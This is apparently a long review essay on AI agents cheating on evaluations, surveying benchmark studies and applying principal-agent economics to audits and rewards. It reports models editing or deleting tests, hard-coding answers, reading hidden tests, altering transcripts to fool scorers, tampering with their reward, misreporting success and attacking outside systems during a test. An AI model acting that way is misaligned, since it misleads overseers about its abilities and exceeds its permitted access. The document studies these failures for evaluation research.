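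Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. This is some evidence for the optimistic side, since it suggests that honest work was easier for more capable models. It doesn't show whether faking became easier or harder. The models also differed in ways other than ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that comparing cheating rates across models does not separate the effect of scale from differences in training, prompts and tasks.

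Even a careful experiment would probably overestimate how much effort a model needs to produce a good outcome or to fake one, because the model may miss the easiest way to do either. If the experiment overestimated the effort of honest work, people would be more cautious than they need to be. Overestimating the effort of faking is more dangerous, because evaluators would rely on evidence that a later model could easily forge.

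## What AI systems do when faking is possible

AI agents now cheat often enough to spoil some attempts to measure what they can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through its standard set of software tasks. The set contains over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

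METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

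| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

An evaluator can't simply pick the most reasonable rule, because the results don't show what the model would have done if it had worked honestly. Take ten attempts at tasks of the same length, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. The success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 50% without them. More generally, let $a$ be the share of attempts that succeed honestly and $c$ the share that involve cheating. If $p$ is the share that would have succeeded with honest work throughout, the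 results show only that

$$a \le p \le a+c.$$

Leaving out the cheating attempts gives $a/(1-c)$. This is right only if the model, working honestly, would have succeeded as often on those attempts as it did on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. The usual rule gives a lower limit on honest ability only if METR caught every cheat, since any it missed would have counted as successes.

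METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores support this judgment only if the model couldn't cheat as easily on the other benchmarks.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to decide which attempts were cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the need to decide by making honest success impossible. They had a language model change the tests in two existing sets of programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written task descriptions. If the description implies that a function should return 4, a "one-off" change makes the test require 5. A "conflicting" change adds a test that requires 5 and keeps the one that requires 4. The agent has instructions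 to put the description first, so it can pass only by disobeying them, and its cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

That rate varied widely with the setting. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench, whose problems come from real projects with many files, but only 2.9% of those built from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. All three models had instructions to stop and report any faulty test, and not to modify the tests.

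Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems with conflicting tests under looser instructions and on 1% under the strict ones, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a person helped much more there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without that option, the software kept returning the failed tests and requiring another attempt, even though the agents' instructions were to stop. Much of the cheating by the OpenAI models therefore seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks too, because tests are also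 useful for honest programming.

Some of the agents cheated by editing the tests. Others wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted how many times the tests had called a function so that the function could return a different answer the second time.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used ImpossibleBench about a year later and had to exclude 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because they were broken. In some, for example, the changed test file wouldn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had kept a changed task only if the original solution failed it, but any solution fails a test file that won't compile. The effect on their rates is unclear, because an agent that left a broken file alone would have counted as honest, while one that repaired it might have counted as cheating. Still, the basic result has held up in newer models. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues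 ran three of them on ImpossibleBench in 2026, and the models often deleted the failing test or hard-coded the answer despite instructions not to.

### Cheating on tasks that look possible

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that look possible, because an agent that meets contradictory tests might reasonably conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it. Each task has an assignment that calls for independent work, a way to avoid that work, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one, the agent has to work out from a photograph's contents where it was taken, but a nearby file contains the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing it does not.

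The table shows how often, as a percentage, nine agents tried to cheat in four of the ten categories. In mathematics, cheating could mean opening an archive with a claimed proof. In routine computation, it could mean reading an answer key or using code where an interviewer had forbidden it. In board games, it could mean consulting a chess or Go engine. In software engineering, it meant looking for the existing fix.

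| Agent | Mathematics | Routine computation | Board games | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 62 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 82 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 92 | 43 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 90 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 75 | 100 | 34 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
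| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 52 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 98 | 100 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 98 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

A single cheating rate is a poor summary of a model's behavior, because the rate varies with the task. GPT-6 Sol never cheated by looking for an existing software fix but always cheated at routine computation. The rate also depends on the software through which a model uses its tools. Across nine categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 42% of cases with its developer's software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

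Some AI systems seem to know when they are cheating. After seven of its designs were rejected in a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file in its next step. More generally, agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty did not cheat less than the others.

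Most of these cheats involve reading reference material, and the resulting answer may well be correct. The agent is faking its own ability, which is what the assessor wanted to learn. That matters when people use the score to decide what to trust the model with, but it is different from reporting that a broken program works. The expectation of honest work is partly implicit, so people could disagree about some cases. Phan and colleagues chose to leave it that way because in practice nobody lists every forbidden shortcut, and an explicit ban might alert the agent to the test.

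Explicit bans don't reliably stop the cheating either. In CheatBench, a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" could substantially reduce it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. In the data tasks of Prasad and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt about validity lowered the rates by only six percentage points on average. METR tried several wordings in 2025 and found cheating in 70% to 95% of attempts. The rate was highest when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

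### Whether more capable models cheat more

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes METR's 2025 results. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. Rogero claims that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but he finds mixed evidence on whether they do it more often.

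His case for growing sophistication rests mostly on a series of examples. Early systems stumbled on simple tricks, such as circling a boat to collect points in a racing game instead of finishing the course. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. It obtained them in two runs and failed in sixteen others. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to reveal hidden tests followed in June. But opportunities to cheat also grew during this period, since an agent that can only steer a boat cannot search the internet, however capable it is. People also look much harder for cheating now.

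Comparisons on the same tasks are better evidence. Phan and colleagues gave some of their tasks to two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents and were less likely to use the ones they found. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 successful attempts at existing benchmarks, done for Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. The researchers counted a violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it and a connection to the score. On 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared OpenAI models had passed, GPT-5.1 had violations on two and GPT-5.6 Sol on 71. GPT-5.1 had a violation on only one of those 71 tasks.

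That supports the part of Rogero's claim about finding more ways to cheat. It is weaker evidence that ingenuity is steadily rising, since the most common violation was looking up the finished solution in the project's history. Cheating methods also differ between developers. In ImpossibleBench, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. One of the more intricate cheats, counting function calls, came from an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

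Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI concludes that training details matter as well as raw capability. Task difficulty matters too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents used inside four leading AI companies, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one hard programming task, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

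In the audit by Luo and colleagues, violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro fell in the newest models after an earlier rise. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The audit covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out any task that a model fails once it stops cheating. This explains little of the drop between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the lower rates to better alignment, because access to the project history and the internet also varied between test runs.

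CheatBench suggests that the improvement may be narrow. GPT-6 Astra also didn't look for existing fixes in that study, but it cheated in 90% of the mathematics tasks and all of the routine computation tasks. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model not to use one well-known shortcut, but neither study establishes this.

### Agents that studied their scorer

The best-known case of 2026 happened during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. In July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

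Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to make the record look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

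The agents were thus reasoning about what their evaluator would see and trying to change it, much as the critics of Millidge and Leike expect capable systems to do. But their stated reasons for altering records always concerned the automated scorer, not people. The case is also extreme, because honest work could not have succeeded. AISI saw something similar on a much smaller scale. In a test it had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

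### From flattery to tampering

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model would tamper with its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first task rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. At the end, the model could edit the code that set its reward, although the researchers had never trained it to do so.

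The model raised its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A model without the earlier training never tried to raise its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The setup was artificial because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. Anthropic did not claim that its commercial models would behave this way.

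According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to reward hack sharply increased other misconduct, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable reduced the misconduct, although researchers don't fully understand why and have found gaps in the method. Phan and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which agents trained on deliberately vulnerable tasks attacked other organisations' systems in a simulation to get higher rewards.

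In all of these experiments, researchers trained models to cheat to see what else the models would do. The recent benchmarks tested commercial models without this training and found cheating far more often than one time in 730. Most of that cheating was much less serious than rewriting the reward, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

### When the evaluator is a person

Most of this evidence concerns flawed tests and automated scorers. The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues is unusual because people judged the work, but its results are disputed.

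Newer evidence about people is less direct. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that searched real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. These cases resemble the repair agent with the misleading closing message, although the figure doesn't show how many users believed the agents' reports.

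There are also signs that training can teach a model to write for its reviewers. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In CheatBench's conversations, models moved their probability estimates toward the user's views or interests by 9% to 35% of the available distance. This is less serious than forging evidence, but it affects people who rely directly on a model's judgment.

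### Cheating that nobody notices

All of these cases involve cheating that somebody caught, so they probably make agents look clumsier than they are. ImpossibleBench gives some idea of how much automated reviewers miss, because a model can pass its impossible tasks only by breaking the instructions. Two Claude models that reviewed the records of passing attempts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

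In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to replace outdated database settings, but the test had been changed to require the program to prefer an old setting to the new one. The agent satisfied the test and explained its choice as backward compatibility, a common reason for keeping old behaviour. The reviewing model accepted this explanation and missed the cheat. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

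If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the cheating and raises no false alarms, a detected rate $m$ implies a true rate of $m/d$. With the SWE-bench figures, a detected rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 15% and 24%. The SWE-bench figures come from 2025 models, and both agents and reviewers have changed since. They also cover only the kinds of cheating that contradictory tests provoke. AISI calls its rates lower bounds. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results, but it couldn't know about cheating that its staff failed to recognise.

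Other biases push the rates up. CheatBench deliberately uses tasks with planted opportunities to cheat and on which honest work is difficult, so its rates shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary work that agents fake. Luo and colleagues found violations much less often in Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, where the rate was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 5% for several other models.

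Closing a loophole can help, but the first fix may leave another open. In one task that Luo and colleagues examined, a fix stopped the AI from reaching a hidden test through the project history but left a readable copy elsewhere. The AI found that copy in one of seven new attempts. After the team removed it, the AI never reached the test in new attempts and succeeded honestly in one.

METR drew some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour, which suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The fall in GPT-6 Astra's violations could in principle have this cause, but the model still cheated visibly in nine out of ten of CheatBench's mathematics tasks, so it was evidently not hiding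 everything.

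## Rewarding an agent that can falsify its results

Lenders, insurers and employers dealt with faked results long before AI developers did. A borrower can hide profits, a policyholder can inflate a claim, and a salesman can record next month's orders early. Economists study such cases in principal-agent theory. The principal wants something done, and the agent who does it has other interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Pay can depend only on what the principal can observe, so the principal looks for the payment rule that works best once the agent has adapted to it.

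The branch of the theory closest to AI training deals with moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes this as an incentive problem that arises when an action has a downside for the agent and others observe it only imperfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify the intended behaviour in some situations. A reward for passing tests is incomplete in this way if it doesn't specify what the agent may do to the tests.

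### Paying to learn the truth, or to distort it

In one type of model, the truth can be verified at a cost. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two parties, such as a firm and an outside investor. The firm's project has a random return that only the firm sees. An audit reveals the return to the investor without error but uses up resources. The firm bears this cost, although it can pass it on through the terms of the deal. The two sides agree in advance which returns will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay for each return. The firm then learns the return and decides whether to ask for an audit.

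Under this setup, the firm must pay the same amount $C$ for every return that it doesn't have to prove, because otherwise it would always pay the smallest amount allowed. When the contract calls for an audit, the payment plus the audit's cost must be less than $C$, or the firm wouldn't ask for one. Townsend shows that, under fairly standard assumptions about risk and audit costs, the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when the return is below some threshold.

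That is roughly how debt works. Suppose the firm owes 50 and an audit costs 5. If the project returns 80, the firm pays 50 and nobody checks its books. If it returns 30, the firm defaults, pays for the audit and hands over, say, 20. A firm that made 80 gains nothing by claiming to have made 30, because the audit would reveal the 80. An insurance deductible has the same structure, since nobody investigates a loss too small to claim for.

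Townsend also found that random audits can do better. A firm that reports a low return may still have enough reason to be honest if an audit is likely but not certain, and the two sides save on audits. With severe enough punishments, audits could be almost arbitrarily rare, though without any chance of an audit the punishments would deter nobody. Townsend regarded this result as a major criticism of his own explanation of debt, which relies on audits that are certain.

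The other type of model offers no such access to the truth. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989), a risk-averse agent with an uncertain endowment contracts with a risk-neutral partner. Everyone can see the size of the endowment, but the agent can pay to falsify what they see. The contract therefore has to make falsification unprofitable.

For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that prevents all falsification keeps the payment constant over a range of low endowments. The payment rises over a range of high endowments, but by less than one unit for each additional unit of endowment.

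If the agent couldn't falsify its results, the partner could take on all the risk by collecting every unit above a fixed amount. But if the agent can hide units at a cost of 0.3 each, it gains 0.7 from each unit it hides under this contract. Lowering the slope, so that the partner collects only 0.3 of each additional unit, removes this gain but leaves the agent bearing more risk, even when it hides nothing. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may include some falsification, although not at the highest endowments.

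*Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) treats costly verification and costly falsification as the two main approaches to insurance fraud. An insurer can pay to check a claim, perhaps using signs of fraud to choose which claims to check, while a policyholder can spend money to make a false claim hard to detect. Both also happen in AI evaluation. An evaluator who doubts a patch can pay an expert to examine it, which resembles Townsend's audit as long as the expert can settle the question. When nobody can follow a plan, as in the SmartVault, the evaluator is more like Lacker and Weinberg's partner.

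### What a stronger reward buys

The following model, which is only illustrative, puts honest work and falsification side by side. An agent chooses an amount $e$ of real effort and an amount $m$ of falsification. The evaluator sees only their sum, the score, and pays $b$ for each unit of it:

$$\text{reward}=b(e+m).$$

Real effort costs the agent $ae^2/2$ and falsification costs it $km^2/2$, so each further unit of either costs more than the last. A large $k$ means that faking is expensive. The agent maximises

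$$b(e+m)-\frac{a e^2}{2}-\frac{k m^2}{2},$$

and therefore chooses

$$e=\frac{b}{a},\qquad m=\frac{b}{k}.$$

A stronger reward buys more of both. Suppose that each unit of real effort is worth 1 and falsification is worth nothing. The reward only moves value from the evaluator to the agent, so their joint surplus is

$$S=e-\frac{a e^2}{2}-\frac{k m^2}{2}.$$

Substituting the agent's choices and maximising over $b$ gives

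$$b=\frac{k}{a+k}.$$

The table sets $a=1$ and compares an agent that finds faking expensive with one that finds it cheap.

| | Faking expensive ($k=4$) | Faking cheap ($k=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward $b$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Real effort $e$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Falsification $m$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score the evaluator sees | 1 | 1 |
| Surplus | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the agent could not falsify its results, the best reward would be 1 and the surplus 0.5. An evaluator who kept the reward at 1 when $k=0.25$ would get one unit of real effort and four of falsification, and the surplus would be −1.5. Weak rewards are therefore sensible when falsification is easy, even though the agent then does little work.

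Weak rewards don't make the score more honest, however. The real share of the score is

$$\frac{e}{e+m}=\frac{k}{a+k}$$

for any reward above zero. Lowering $b$ reduces work and faking in proportion, so the only benefit is that the agent wastes less effort on faking. The share depends on $k/a$, which means that a more capable agent fakes a larger part of its score only if faking gets cheaper faster than honest work does.

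So far, the model counts falsification as harmful only because it uses up effort. False evidence also leads people to rely on things that don't work. If each unit of falsification does additional harm $h$, the best reward falls to

$$b=\frac{k-ah}{a+k},$$

or to zero if $h\ge k/a$. With expensive faking and $h=1$, it drops from 0.8 to 0.6. With cheap faking, a harm of only a quarter of the value of real work is enough to make any reward based on the score worse than none.

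### When audits stop falsification from paying

An evaluator who can sometimes learn the truth doesn't have to rely on weak rewards. Suppose that she audits a share $p$ of attempts, that an audit detects falsification with probability $d$, and that the agent pays a penalty $t$ for each unit detected. The agent then chooses

$$m=\max\left(0,\frac{b-pdt}{k}\right),$$

and stops falsifying once

$$pdt\ge b.$$

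If she audits one attempt in ten and the audits catch half of the falsification, a reward of 1 requires a penalty of at least 20. She can then use the full reward without encouraging any falsification, though she still has to run the audits.

Often the penalty is a fixed amount $L$, however much the agent has faked. The agent's best fake without a penalty earns it a net gain of $b^2/(2k)$, so deterrence requires

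$$pdL\ge\frac{b^2}{2k}.$$

With the same audits and a reward of 1, the penalty has to be 2.5 when $k=4$ and 40 when $k=0.25$. A fixed penalty is less effective when faking is easier, because the agent can fake more for the same punishment.

In both cases a larger penalty can make up for fewer audits, but nothing can make up for audits that never detect a certain kind of fake. For that kind, $d=0$, so the expected penalty is zero however large $t$ or $L$ is. Harsh penalties also fall on honest agents when an audit raises a false alarm, which limits how far an evaluator should replace audits with larger penalties.

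*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested audits in actual training. A weak check rewarded language models for solving problems, and a stronger, more expensive check audited some of the solutions. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, auditing 10% of the solutions that passed the weak check left cheating at 40% and 45% late in two training runs. Auditing 20% reduced it to 0.12% and 0.27%. This drop looks like the threshold in the model, at least for these problems.

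Penalties also affected how much the agent cheated. In one comparison, the researchers audited the same eight groups of solutions at each step, chosen because few solutions in them passed. Cheating stayed at 46% when an audited solution received the reward that the stronger check would have given it, but fell to 0.04% with a penalty designed to discourage cheating.

But a larger penalty did not reliably make up for fewer audits. With a much heavier penalty and an audit rate of only 10%, cheating fell to 2% early in training, then rose to about 10%, and reached 45% soon after the researchers restarted part of the training procedure. An employee who knows the penalty might have stayed honest throughout, but a policy in training changes in response to the attempts it makes. A plausible but unproven explanation for the relapse is that once the policy rarely cheated, too few cheats were caught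 to counteract the occasional successful one.

The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of severity. That study used GRPO, a method that judges each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. Some versions divide the difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for one attempt and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose that a group has $n$ attempts, one of which gets caught, while all the others earn the same higher reward. The caught attempt then has

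$$A=-\sqrt{n-1},$$

which is about −2.6 for a group of eight, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. A larger penalty raises the standard deviation by the same factor as the difference. If the other attempts include both honest successes and honest failures, a huge penalty also shrinks the difference between those two. Townsend's almost costless audits depend on punishments that hurt more as they grow, and this kind of training largely removes that property.

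An auditor also needs a reason to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a solver and an auditor who each respond to incentives. If an audit costs the auditor 1 and catching a fake is worth 20, auditing breaks even when 5% of the work is fake. Below that rate, the auditor stops auditing. In equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver therefore makes the auditor check less often but leaves the rate of faking at 5%. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Laboratory experiments cited in the paper found that people did inspect less when punishments were higher, although offenders also responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts.

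Developers can avoid the paradox by fixing the audit rate in the training program, so that it stays the same even when audits find few fakes. An AI auditor rewarded only for catching fakes could still have the problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient policies for choosing whom to audit, but leaves open how to extend its guarantees to noisy or partial verification. AI evaluators most need guarantees for that case, because their audits miss some fakes.

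### Work that is hard to measure

An agent can also earn a good score without falsifying anything, by neglecting whatever the score leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. It discusses the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests covered. There was also a case of falsification in 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

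One of their results concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and gives good advice, and the job is worthless to her without that care. The contractor can shift attention freely between speed and care. He doesn't mind working up to a certain amount, so for a fixed payment he will do that much and divide it as she asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his attention into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and she can measure lateness perfectly.

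The result is extreme because the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes for the contractor. If doing one task made the other easier, rewarding the measured task could improve both. A programmer who has to understand a bug to pass the tests may also explain the repair better. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that their incentive problem could come from an agent manipulating the measure instead of random error, and that with suitable manipulation costs the best incentives would be the same.

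A fixed wage has no exact equivalent in reinforcement learning. If every attempt earns the same reward, the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. The nearest equivalent is to leave the flawed score out of training and rely on what the model learned from other sources, such as text or examples. That may work well when the model already does decent work without an incentive, as the contractor does, but it gives up the improvement the reward was meant to produce.

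Other remedies in the same work seem easier to use. When a firm can't measure an employee's main job well, it can restrict their outside activities instead of relying on rewards. Developers can likewise stop a coding agent from writing to the test files. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong incentives for the first don't distract the second. Separating tasks is less promising if the same model does both jobs, because training on the measured tasks changes the model that does the rest.

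*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this theory to AI formally. Let $w_i$ be how much people value quality $i$ and $r_i$ how much the evaluation rewards it. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort as if it valued a measured quality at

$$\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$$

and an unmeasured one at $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $\lambda$ is the extent to which the evaluation drives its behaviour. Developers could in principle estimate these weights before release and predict which qualities the agent will neglect most.

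Unmeasured quality can still improve as agents become more capable. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each is produced in proportion to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one of them, with $r_1=w_1=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. People would split the effort equally, but the agent puts 80% into the measured quality. With a budget of 10, the unmeasured quality gets 2 units of effort instead of 5. With a budget of 40, it gets 8, which is less than the ideal 20 but more than the 5 it would get from a weaker agent that split a budget of 10 equally.

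The same paper claims that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools can interact in a way that matters, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to evaluate and a hundred give at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover 91% of the minimum for ten tools and 10% of the minimum for a hundred. The counting is right, but a test of the finished product can check many interactions at once, and the uncovered ones may not matter much. The claim also relies on lower coverage always meaning greater distortion, which the paper's main theorem doesn't prove. The paper also suggests that a sufficiently capable agent would switch from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, but this remains a conjecture. In the effort model, that switch would correspond to a sharp fall in $k$.

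### When a score rewards improvement

Changing what counts toward a score only sometimes repairs it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which scoring rules lead agents to put effort where the evaluator wants it. In their model, agents turn effort into observable features, and the rule rewards those features. If an agent can improve its features by moving effort from the intended activity to unintended ones, no rule will produce the intended behaviour.

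Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an hour of honest work on program repair raises both the test score and the reviewer's rating by 1. An hour of hard-coding answers raises only the test score, by 3, and an hour of polishing the closing message raises only the rating, by 3. Half an hour of each trick then raises both measures by 1.5. Since that is more than honest work adds to either measure, no choice of weights can favour honest work.

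Now suppose that the reviewer runs the program herself, and an hour spent on the message raises her rating by only 0.5. Mixing the tricks can no longer match honest work on both measures. With weight $w_T$ on the tests and $w_R$ on the rating, honest work beats hard-coding when

$$w_T+w_R>3w_T,$$

that is, when the rating counts for more than twice as much as the tests. It always beats polishing the message. The better review made an honest rule possible, but the evaluator still had to choose the weights correctly. Giving the two measures equal weight would have continued to reward hard-coding.

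Adding a check is therefore useful if it rules out a combination of tricks that beats honest work on everything the evaluator can see. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to more general costs and to agents that don't fully know the scoring rule. Keeping the rule secret may help against an agent that gets one attempt, but in training, repeated rewards can strengthen tricks that score well under the rule even if the agent has never seen it.

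### Whether agency theory applies to AI

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against a scenario by Christiano in which AI systems game whatever standards people apply and people eventually lose control. He says the fear doesn't fit what economists have learned about agency failures. People manage to hire agents who know more than they do about medicine, law or repairs, and they usually pay too much or get somewhat less than they wanted.

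*And the AI would have got away with it too if*, a reply to Hanson, points out that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. It argues that Hanson's reassurance depends on institutions or rivals preventing the worst abuses, and that the question is whether they could do the same with powerful AI. That seems to describe the disagreement correctly. The audit condition represents courts and auditors through $p$, $d$ and the penalty, but the theory takes these as given and doesn't show that they stay high enough.

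Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), concluded that few of the literature's results transfer easily to AI. Economists' models seldom include an agent more intelligent than the principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. The literature also concentrates on agency rents, the extra pay that agents can get because of their position, and these are only part of what people fear from AI.

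Readers of the post disputed even how imperfect monitoring produces rents. One way is through a limit on punishment. Suppose that the worst a principal can do is dismiss the agent, who then loses a job worth $R$ more than the alternatives. If shirking saves the agent $c$ and gets noticed with probability $q$, the agent works only if

$$qR\ge c.$$

If the principal catches shirking one time in ten, the job must be worth at least ten times what the agent would gain by shirking. Carlier and Davidson still thought that extending agency models might be useful, because rents of this kind could let AI agents accumulate wealth and influence. Their argument concerns systems acting in the economy, but during training a policy can't save its reward as income, and the reward mainly affects what the policy does next.

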